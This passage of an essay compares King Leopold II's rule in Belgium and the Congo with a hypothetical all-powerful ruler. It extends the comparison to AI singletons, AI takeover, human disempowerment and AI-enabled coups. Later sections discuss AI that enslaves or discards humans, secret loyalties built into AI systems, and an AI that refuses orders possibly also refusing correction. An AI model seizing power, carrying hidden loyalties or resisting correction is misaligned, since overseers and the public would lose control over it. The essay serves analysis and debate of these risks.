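The Congo fits the theory better than Belgium does. When Leopold became king, only 137,000 Belgians could vote, about 2 per cent of the population. Child workers had no vote, and few of the workers who wanted to strike can have had one, so it isn't obvious why a government that answered to wealthier men passed laws for them. Fear of unrest may be part of the answer. Leopold also helped to bring in votes for all adult men, which the theory would lead us to expect him to resist, because it implies that a ruler prefers the smallest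 coalition he can get.

### A ruler with a share in his subjects' prosperity

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives a reason to expect better from a ruler whom nobody can vote out. It cites an Italian villager who preferred monarchy because a king owns the country and will repair it as an owner repairs the wiring in his house. Olson compares a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down, keeps other thieves away and takes a regular share as tax. People who can keep the rest have a reason to plant and build, so the stationary bandit ends up with more. In the 1920s, most people under the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred his heavy taxes to roving bandits' raids.

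Let $Y(G)$ be the country's income when the ruler spends $G$ on public goods, and let $s$ be the share of income that he takes. He keeps $sY(G)-G$, which is highest when

$$sY'(G)=1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad Y'(G)=\frac{1}{s}$$

A ruler who takes a third of the country's income therefore stops spending on public goods once an extra unit of spending adds only three units to that income. Suppose that income is $Y=60\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is his spending on public goods. He spends 100, income is 600, and he collects 200, which leaves him a profit of 100 and his subjects 400. The country as a whole would do best if he spent 900, but with no public goods it would have no income.

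Olson's ruler provides public goods because his revenue grows with his subjects' income, while the ruler with ten supporters has a fixed budget and provides none. Leopold's money came at first from ivory and later mostly from wild rubber, so a Congolese farmer who grew twice as much food would have added little to his revenue. Roes explains that the Congo had little economic activity to tax and that Leopold had little capital, so his government took labour and produce directly. In terms of the formula, $s$ was close to zero for most of what people produced for themselves, so he had little reason to spend money helping them produce it.

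Leopold did need workers, and he reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. But a soldier on commission earned more by collecting more rubber that month and gained nothing if the village prospered ten years later. So his men there behaved like roving bandits, even though Leopold expected to keep ruling.

Olson argues that a ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any property that would yield less than its value in tax during that year, and that a ruler with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit. He therefore sees a ruler's security as a great advantage, and thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". Leopold held the Congo for 23 years, which suggests that security isn't enough if the ruler gains nothing from what his subjects produce for themselves.

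Rulers may also value other things above revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the ruler as a kind of profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson accepts part of this, writing that autocrats harm their societies most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. Leopold spent heavily on expeditions to the Nile and on grand buildings in Belgium.

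Now suppose a ruler already has all the material goods he wants. He needs no taxes and gains nothing by forcing people to collect rubber, so the main motive for the violence in the Congo would disappear. The reason Olson gives for a ruler to look after his subjects would also disappear, because their prosperity would be worth nothing to this ruler. He might leave them alone or build them hospitals, but he would need a reason other than money to do either.

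### When a leader dies in office

If incentives explained everything, it would hardly matter who the ruler was. Jones and Olken (2005) tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* by looking only at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Other changes of leader would be misleading evidence, because poor growth can bring a leader down. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 usable cases.

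For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always fluctuates, so they asked whether these changes were larger than the country's usual fluctuations would produce. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change around death $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ the usual variance of yearly growth in that country, $T$ the five years, and $Z$ the number of deaths. Their measure is

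$$J=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2/T}$$

If leaders make no difference, $J$ should be about 1. The p-value is the probability of getting a $J$ at least as high as the one observed if leaders made no difference.

| Leaders who died | Number | $J$ | p-value | Estimated effect of a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 0.057 | 1.5 percentage points of growth a year |
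| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 0.019 | 2.1 percentage points of growth a year |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 0.46 | None detected |

An extra 2.1 percentage points of growth a year would make a country about 50 per cent richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The effect was especially clear among nine autocrats who ruled without any political parties, while Jones and Olken found no effect among fifteen whose countries had parties. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash.

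Growth improved in both examples, but it didn't generally rise when an autocrat died. The average change was only 0.4 percentage points, because some countries did worse under the next leader. Deng, who led China through much of its later boom, was also an autocrat. Growth seems to depend more on who is in charge under autocracy, for better or worse. Jones and Olken suggest that democratic institutions might have stopped Deng's policies as well as Machel's.

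Jones and Olken's study included only 22 democrats, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of the same question, points out that its results tell us little about any particular leader. Growth is also a poor measure of how a ruler treats people. Rubber exports from the Congo soared while the population fell, so income per head might have looked healthy under Leopold.

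### Race, distance and Mobutu

Bueno de Mesquita calls the case nearly perfect because Leopold's upbringing, religion and character were the same in both countries. That is true, but the people he ruled differed in almost every way. The Congolese were Africans under a European king at a time when many Europeans thought them inferior. They lived thousands of kilometres away, and he never had to see what his agents did. Perhaps he would have treated the Belgians far better than the Congolese even as absolute ruler of both countries.

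Bueno de Mesquita answers by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory for 32 years from 1965. Mobutu was Congolese and lived in the country. He got rid of competitive elections, relied on a small coalition and stole vast sums while most people stayed poor. Since he shared his subjects' race, racism can't explain how he treated them.

This comparison is good evidence that a small coalition can lead to plunder without racism or distance, but weaker evidence about the scale of the killing. Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions. Even allowing for the poor records, racism or distance could account for part of that gap, and he accepts that racism may have played some role. A better test would compare Leopold's Congo with a European country under an absolute ruler, or with an African colony whose inhabitants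 could vote, in the same period.

Other colonies raise a further doubt. Roes thinks historians have paid too much attention to Leopold's character and too little to causes of violence that his regime shared with other colonial governments. France, which had an elected parliament, also leased much of its own Congo territory to private companies. This is consistent with selectorate theory, because French ministers needed the support of French voters, not of Africans. But it shows that limits on a ruler's power protect only the people the ruler must answer to, so the limits on Leopold as king of Belgium did not protect the Congolese.

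### How much power Leopold really had

Leopold owned the Congo on paper, but he couldn't bring about whatever he wanted there. In terms of the thought experiment, his genie was rather unreliable and could be revoked. His officials were few and widely scattered. According to Roes, they had to rely on mercenaries and on local rulers whom the government called allied chiefs, several of whom had their own armed forces. Parts of the army mutinied, and the conquest was still incomplete in 1908, when foreign campaigners and the Belgian parliament made Leopold give up the territory.

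Leopold's weakness may have made the violence worse. Roes explains that the government couldn't supervise workers directly, because they were spread thinly over a huge forest and the state had few staff. The state used hostages and terror instead. A ruler with a perfect genie would not have needed either to get the rubber. This is Yudkowsky's point about an all-powerful owner, who could never claim that cruelty was necessary.

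But needing other people also restrained Leopold. He had to keep enough workers alive to gather rubber, pay the men who forced them to work, and keep the governments of Europe from turning against him. Every human ruler has needs of this kind, so the historical record can show what happens as a ruler's coalition shrinks from millions of people to a few thousand, but not what happens when a ruler needs nobody.

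### Who ends up ruling

Rulers aren't a random sample of people. Most people never try to rule, for lack of opportunity or interest, and those who succeed have usually beaten others who also tried. Olson thinks governments of large societies normally began with whoever could "organize the greatest capacity for violence". He adds that the leaders of most coups have made themselves dictators.

Selection of this kind can make unchecked power look more corrupting than it is. If one person in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless people are fifty times as likely as others to win power, about a third of rulers will be ruthless even if power changes nobody's character. A genie given to a random person would have a ruthless owner only one time in a hundred.

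It would help to know whether autocrats who fought their way to power rule differently from those who inherited it or were chosen by their predecessors. Jones and Olken compared how much economic growth changed when leaders died, using 13 who had seized power and 13 who hadn't. Individual leaders seemed to have a somewhat stronger effect among those who had seized it, but there were too few cases to be sure. The size of the change also doesn't show which group ruled better.

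Leopold inherited the Belgian throne, which makes him closer to a randomly chosen person than a general who leads a coup would be. But he sought out the Congo. He had already tried and failed to get a colony in several other parts of the world, and he kept trying although many Belgian politicians thought a colony would cost too much. His record in the Congo is therefore evidence about a man who badly wanted a country of his own, and it may be weaker evidence of what an heir without that ambition would have done with one.

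## A world ruled by one all-powerful agent

King Leopold II needed other people's help to keep control of the Congo. An all-powerful ruler would need no one's help and could not lose power, so everyone else's life would depend on what that ruler wanted.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as having a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Its power is not absolute, since it might still be unable to cure a disease. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. A world government would not be one if independent colonies in space could challenge it.

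People might also barely notice a singleton. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise lets people pursue their own goals as they do in a liberal democracy. The hard cases are those in which one agent makes the decisions and nobody can remove it or move out of its reach.

### Why anyone would want a single ruler

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Two countries may both prefer that neither builds new weapons, yet each builds them because it can't trust the other. Such a race is expensive even if it never leads to war, and with future weapons it might end in extinction. Rival space colonists might likewise use up resources that all of them need. Bostrom also worries that one state or small group could gain a decisive technology and use it to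 plunder everyone else. A singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the fullest case in his essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is his name for competition that nobody controls, in which people give up things they value in order to win. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. A group of rats that gives up art to look for food then leaves more descendants, so art dies out even though no rat wanted it to. Suppose half the rats make art at first and leave 1 per cent fewer descendants than the others in each generation. After 500 generations, fewer than one rat in a hundred makes art.

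A society can also be cruel without a cruel ruler. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates this, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. An outsider with enough power could quickly end it.

A community of art-loving rats could wall itself off, but the rats outside would keep competing and eventually overrun it. Alexander therefore wants "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and hopes that a superintelligent machine could do the job. He thinks only a ruler without rivals can protect what people value, because any other ruler would be under pressure to sacrifice values for power. Some of his readers pointed out that human kings were always under this pressure, since they had to satisfy their generals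 and officials.

Alexander admits that if one agent coordinates everything, "you risk Stalin". Carlsmith reads him as willing to accept much of that risk, and replies that the case for such an agent depends on facts nobody has established. One is how much decency puts an agent at a disadvantage in competition. If the art-making rats in Alexander's example left as many descendants as the rest, they would need no protection. Another is how well very intelligent agents could make and keep agreements without a ruler. They might, for example, end an arms race with a treaty that each could verify.

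Hanson also disagrees with Alexander, for a different reason. In *Earth A Status Report* he argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for "system rot", the decay of institutions. When one state decays, others can overtake it, but a gardener that ruled everything would have no competitors. Hanson adds that central rulers might forbid people to settle distant places where they would be harder to control. His fear that the institution that stops competition will itself decay is compatible with Alexander's fear that competition will eventually destroy everything people value.

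### A ruler with no interest in people

Even if the ruler is the pie-lover from the genie argument, who has no feelings about anyone else, a parable about bees offers some hope. Around 10,000 BC, clever bees notice that humans are becoming powerful and warn that humans may one day enslave or exterminate them. Humans do become powerful, but the bees are too pessimistic, because humans learn that bees pollinate their crops, which gives humans a reason to protect them.

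The parable is part of a broader argument that extermination is rare in nature. Some species help each other, and others keep apart, as people and jellyfish mostly do. Many ignore each other, as people ignore plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy another species, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. According to this argument, ability alone is therefore no reason to expect a catastrophe.

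The argument works best for agents that can still hurt each other. A gang may leave a weaker gang alone because even a weak gang can do a lot of damage if desperate. An all-powerful ruler has no such reason for restraint. In the examples from nature, human indifference is safe only for species that live where people don't want to build anything. The argument includes the concession that people have harmed many rainforest species without wanting to. A ruler who wanted the whole surface of the Earth for orchards could harm us in the same way.

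Usefulness protects the bees only while nothing can replace them. Let $v$ be the value to the ruler of the work its subjects do, $m$ the cost of having machines do it instead, and $k$ the value of the land and other resources that the subjects use. The ruler won't pay more for the work than a machine would cost, so a purely self-interested ruler gains from keeping its subjects only if

$$\min(v,m)>k$$

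If bees do work worth 100 to the ruler, a machine to replace them costs 200, and their meadows would be worth 10 if cleared, the ruler gains by keeping the bees. If the cost of the machine falls to 5, the ruler gains more by replacing the bees and clearing the meadows, even though pollination is still worth 100. People with nothing left to offer the ruler are in the same position as the bees once the machine costs 5.

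The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this applies to slavery as well as extermination. An AI has a motive to control people if it wants their labour or fears what they might do. It would therefore control them only if it were strong enough to do so but still weak enough to need or fear them. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. He isn't sure it exists, since any AI able to control people might already be too capable to have either motive. An AI that passed through the zone might conquer people and later leave them alone.

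An all-powerful ruler is well beyond the Goldilocks zone. It has no reason to enslave anybody, but as Bales notes, it has also lost one reason not to harm them. Their fate then depends on whether it cares about people at all. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could keep humanity alive with a very small share of its resources, but would do so only if it cared at least slightly. The post suggests that an AI that learned from human writing might care that much, just as people would probably not want to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out.

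Carlsmith agrees that if nearly all power belonged to agents who cared nothing for us, we shouldn't be surprised if they treated us badly. One of his readers accepted this but warned against the stronger claim that every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. Ordinary population growth also brings people with different values into the world, and it isn't obvious that any of us would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion. This is a good reason not to fear every new agent, but it is less reassuring about a single ruler, because the newcomers in the reader's example can trade with us and none of them can overrule all the rest.

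### A ruler that means well

A kind ruler would not clear the meadows, but it would still have to decide what to do for its subjects. Carlsmith doubts that anyone's idea of a good world is safe to impose on everything.

Carlsmith's doubt begins with the experience of people who tried to fix a partner, plan an economy or design a perfect city, and learned that they should have controlled less. He mentions them in his series of essays *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Societies developed checks and balances and individual rights partly in response to such failures. People who hope for a gardener can answer that the planners failed because they knew too little and were too weak to carry out their plans, and that a superintelligent machine would have neither problem.

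That answer accounts for only part of the record, because knowledge helps a ruler achieve its goals but doesn't ensure that those goals are good. A city planner who knew exactly how every street would turn out could still design a city that its inhabitants hated.

Carlsmith's other argument concerns how much human values differ. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future that lacks just one of the things people care about might be worth almost nothing. One of his examples is a world without boredom, whose inhabitants repeat a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would consider such a world excellent. This suggests that if small differences in values are disastrous when an AI rules, they could also be disastrous when a human does.

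A small model shows why these differences matter more as power grows. Suppose that a society divides 100 units of effort between bliss and variety, and that Ann cares only about bliss. Ben thinks bliss is worthless without variety, so if $b$ units go to bliss, he values the result at

$$V=\frac{b(100-b)}{25}$$

Ben's best outcome is an even split, which he values at 100. In ordinary politics, Ann might manage to raise $b$ from 50 to 55, which lowers Ben's value only to 99. If Ann becomes all-powerful, she puts all 100 units into bliss, and Ben's value falls to 0. Ben might not notice that they disagree about anything important until she gains control.

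Alexander makes a similar point by comparing moral theories to train lines that share a track for several stations and then end in different cities. The theories agree on familiar questions, such as whether to steal from the poor, partly because people designed them to fit the same judgements. Carlsmith compares a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible with one who cares only about preventing suffering. They might give to the same charities today, but with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

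Carlsmith calls the idea that people would agree on values if they thought for long enough a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Events can show someone that their belief about the world is false, but they can't show someone in the same way that it is wrong to value bliss over variety. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so two selfish people can agree on all the facts and still both want the same house.

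Carlsmith then follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion, which he rejects. If every small difference in values is fatal, people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later selves, since reading a book might slightly change what they want. He thinks that a great many people would produce a far better future than a paperclip-maker would, and he doubts that we should judge one another by what we would do as rulers of the universe. People with different values live together fairly well at present because nobody has that much power. He therefore thinks the danger comes as much from the balance of power as from anyone's values.

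He adds that a balance of power isn't enough by itself. A world divided among AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks might have no people, even though it would have no dictator. Agents who care about others must hold some of the power, at least enough to protect themselves.

### Mistakes nobody outside can correct

Even a ruler with good values can be wrong about something. Bostrom compares a singleton to a basket that holds all the eggs. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose its people to emigration or its territory to a neighbour. It may also pick up better ideas and inventions from abroad, or its citizens may see that others live better and revolt. None of this can happen under a singleton, because there are no other states outside it.

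Suppose that any government has a 20 per cent chance of going badly wrong. The expected share of people who live under a bad government is then 20 per cent, whether the world has ten independent states of equal size or a singleton. But the chance that everyone lives under one is 20 per cent with a singleton and only about one in ten million with ten states.

A bad singleton might also last forever. Bostrom thinks it could use surveillance and mind control to prevent any challenge from within. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a catastrophe even if people remain numerous and rich. It defines humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost both their influence over civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on a machine, or handing it control for a time, isn't enough. A ruler that people could dismiss after fifty years would not permanently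 disempower them, however much it decided in the meantime.

A ruler that starts out good might also change. If it has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad in any decade and can never turn back, it has about a 37 per cent chance of still being good after a thousand years. A supporter of the gardener can make the same argument against a divided world. If rival powers have a 1 per cent chance per decade of destroying civilization in a war, civilization also has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years. The choice between the two worlds therefore depends heavily on which risk is smaller, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

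A good singleton could lower its own risk. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately maintain different societies in different regions, so that people could compare the results. That would help the ruler notice its mistakes, but the ruler would still decide whether to correct them.

### The kind master

Supporters of the bee parable sometimes go further and suggest that a superior AI might domesticate us. Their example is the Bengal cat, which no longer has to look for food and seems no worse off. If a ruler made no mistakes and gave everyone a long and happy life, would its subjects have anything to complain about?

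By the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, people ruled by an all-powerful agent would be unfree even if it never interfered with them. On one common view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, so a slave whose kind master never gives an order would count as free. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, because the master could start giving orders at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it. The slave also has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of such unchecked power.

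The two definitions also differ on law. A tax collector interferes with a citizen, but need not dominate her if she can challenge the demand in court and help to vote out the government that set the tax. She can therefore be free while paying the tax, though she would be unfree under a master who gave her everything she asked for. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It describes a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power, and counts the loss of human autonomy as an existential risk even if everybody survives. Bales reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks we should want to avoid domination by AI even if it never uses its power against us.

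Bales distinguishes three types of human disempowerment. The last column of the table applies them to a kind, all-powerful ruler, which Bales doesn't do.

| Kind of disempowerment | What people lose | Could a kind, all-powerful ruler prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Their protection against another's illegitimate power over them | Only by giving up the power or placing it under their control |
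| Incapacitation | Their ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and meaning | Yes, easily |
| Disenfranchisement | Their influence on how civilization develops | Only for as long as it lets them decide |

Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad in itself. He says it matters who loses power, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Power over others isn't always domination. A good basketball coach tells the players what to do, but with their consent and for their benefit. In Bales's view, an agent that controls people for its own purposes still dominates them even if they happen to benefit, but the harm of domination has to be weighed against those benefits.

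One could reply that welfare can matter more than freedom from domination. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* objected that the paper doesn't separate a future in which people lose power but live well from one in which they lose power and suffer. The commenter thought the first future was acceptable and also more likely. It is hard to tell the parents of a sick child that they should refuse a cure just because the ruler offering it could have withheld it.

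But an all-powerful agent could end a disease and then give up its power, and the parents would still have a healthy child. Welfare therefore justifies lasting domination only where the benefit would disappear with the ruler. Keeping the peace between armed rivals might be such a case. This is Alexander's reason for wanting a gardener, and it depends on whether rivals could keep the peace by some other means.

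By Pettit's definition, perhaps nobody has ever been free, because any of us could fall victim to a large enough group of neighbours who decided to act together. A defender can answer that there is some check on neighbours, who have to find one another, agree on a plan and risk punishment, while an all-powerful ruler would only have to change its mind.

A kind ruler can also disempower people without giving orders. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their value judgements are not authentically their own. Someone who values a forest and asks an AI to write to the authorities about it has handed over a task, but still knows what they care about. If the AI decides for them whether the forest matters, they have handed over much more, even if it decides wisely. A gardener that gave people what it judged good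 for them would be making such value judgements for everyone.

### People who command obedient machines

An AI that never seeks power could still give its owner absolute power by carrying out every order, much like a genie. Bales mentions that a group of people could use AI systems to take control from everyone else, but he concentrates on AIs that seize power for themselves.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how people could use AI to seize power. It starts from the premise that anyone who seizes a country today needs many helpers, who can refuse. Suppose a general needs all of 20 officers to obey an illegal order, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 1 per cent. If the general can replace the officers with machines that always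 obey, this obstacle disappears.

The Forethought report identifies three main dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that person. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government and army later rely on. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The general in the example needs the loyalty of machines that already control weapons, while a company with sole access might begin with only its computers.

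A human ruler would have human values, which rules out a future of nothing but paperclips. If Carlsmith is right that many people would do much better than that, most of us should prefer a human ruler to a machine that doesn't care about us. But the person who gains that much power won't be chosen at random, as Leopold's pursuit of a colony shows. Human values also include the desire for rank. A machine beyond the Goldilocks zone has no use for subjects, but the fisherman's wife in the Grimms' tale would want them to kneel. That would give her a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them as equals. Until now, every dictator's rule has ended at death if not before, but machines could keep enforcing her orders after she died.

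The obvious defence is to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, as the Forethought report recommends. But an AI that refuses some orders must judge which orders are legitimate, so it might also refuse correction, which people who worry about AI takeover want it to accept. It would have to act like a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd but never refuses to hand in his weapon, even when somebody lies to him about which situation he is in.

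### Dividing the power or holding it in trust

People could divide control of the power so that nobody can use it alone, instead of trying to find the right ruler. Suppose a machine acts only when enough keyholders agree, and each keyholder independently has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of opposing a good use.

| Who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a good use fails |
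|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five keyholders | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five keyholders | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority of five does better than a single ruler on both counts. Requiring all five to agree makes abuse almost impossible but also stops many good actions. The figures depend on the keyholders being independent. Five friends, or five copies of one AI, would offer little more protection than a single ruler.

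The keyholders could also be AI systems. Bales notes that if some AIs cared about people and others didn't, those that cared might build institutions to restrain the rest. AIs would then run the world, but people might still not be dominated, because no AI could use power over them illegitimately.

Keyholders share control of one machine. Giving each person a separate machine would bring back rivals, as breaking up Hanson's ring would. Those rivals would bring back the arms races that made a singleton attractive.

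Another option is to give one agent the power but require the agent to use it on behalf of everyone else. Yudkowsky's hope that a machine would act on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection is one such proposal. The law makes ordinary trusts fairly safe, because a court can replace a trustee who steals from the children whose money she manages. A singleton would have no court above it, so its beneficiaries would have to hope that it had understood them correctly. And if Carlsmith is right that human values may not converge, humanity as a whole might have no single wish for it to carry out.

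It isn't obvious how much control people should want over such a trustee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a disagreement between Sven Nyholm, who questions the assumption that control over AI is always good, and Vacek, who thinks people should have limited but considerable control. The paper proposes that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI. For example, a patient under anaesthetic can't control the surgeon's hands, but she chose the operation and could have chosen another surgeon.

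One of Bostrom's examples, a democratic world republic, suggests a way to keep that kind of choice. It is a singleton because no outside power can challenge it, but its citizens can replace the people who run it. Such a republic could prevent arms races while voters corrected its mistakes. It would protect them from domination only if officials had to leave when they lost an election. That would depend on whether the republic's machines obeyed the constitution or whoever was in office.
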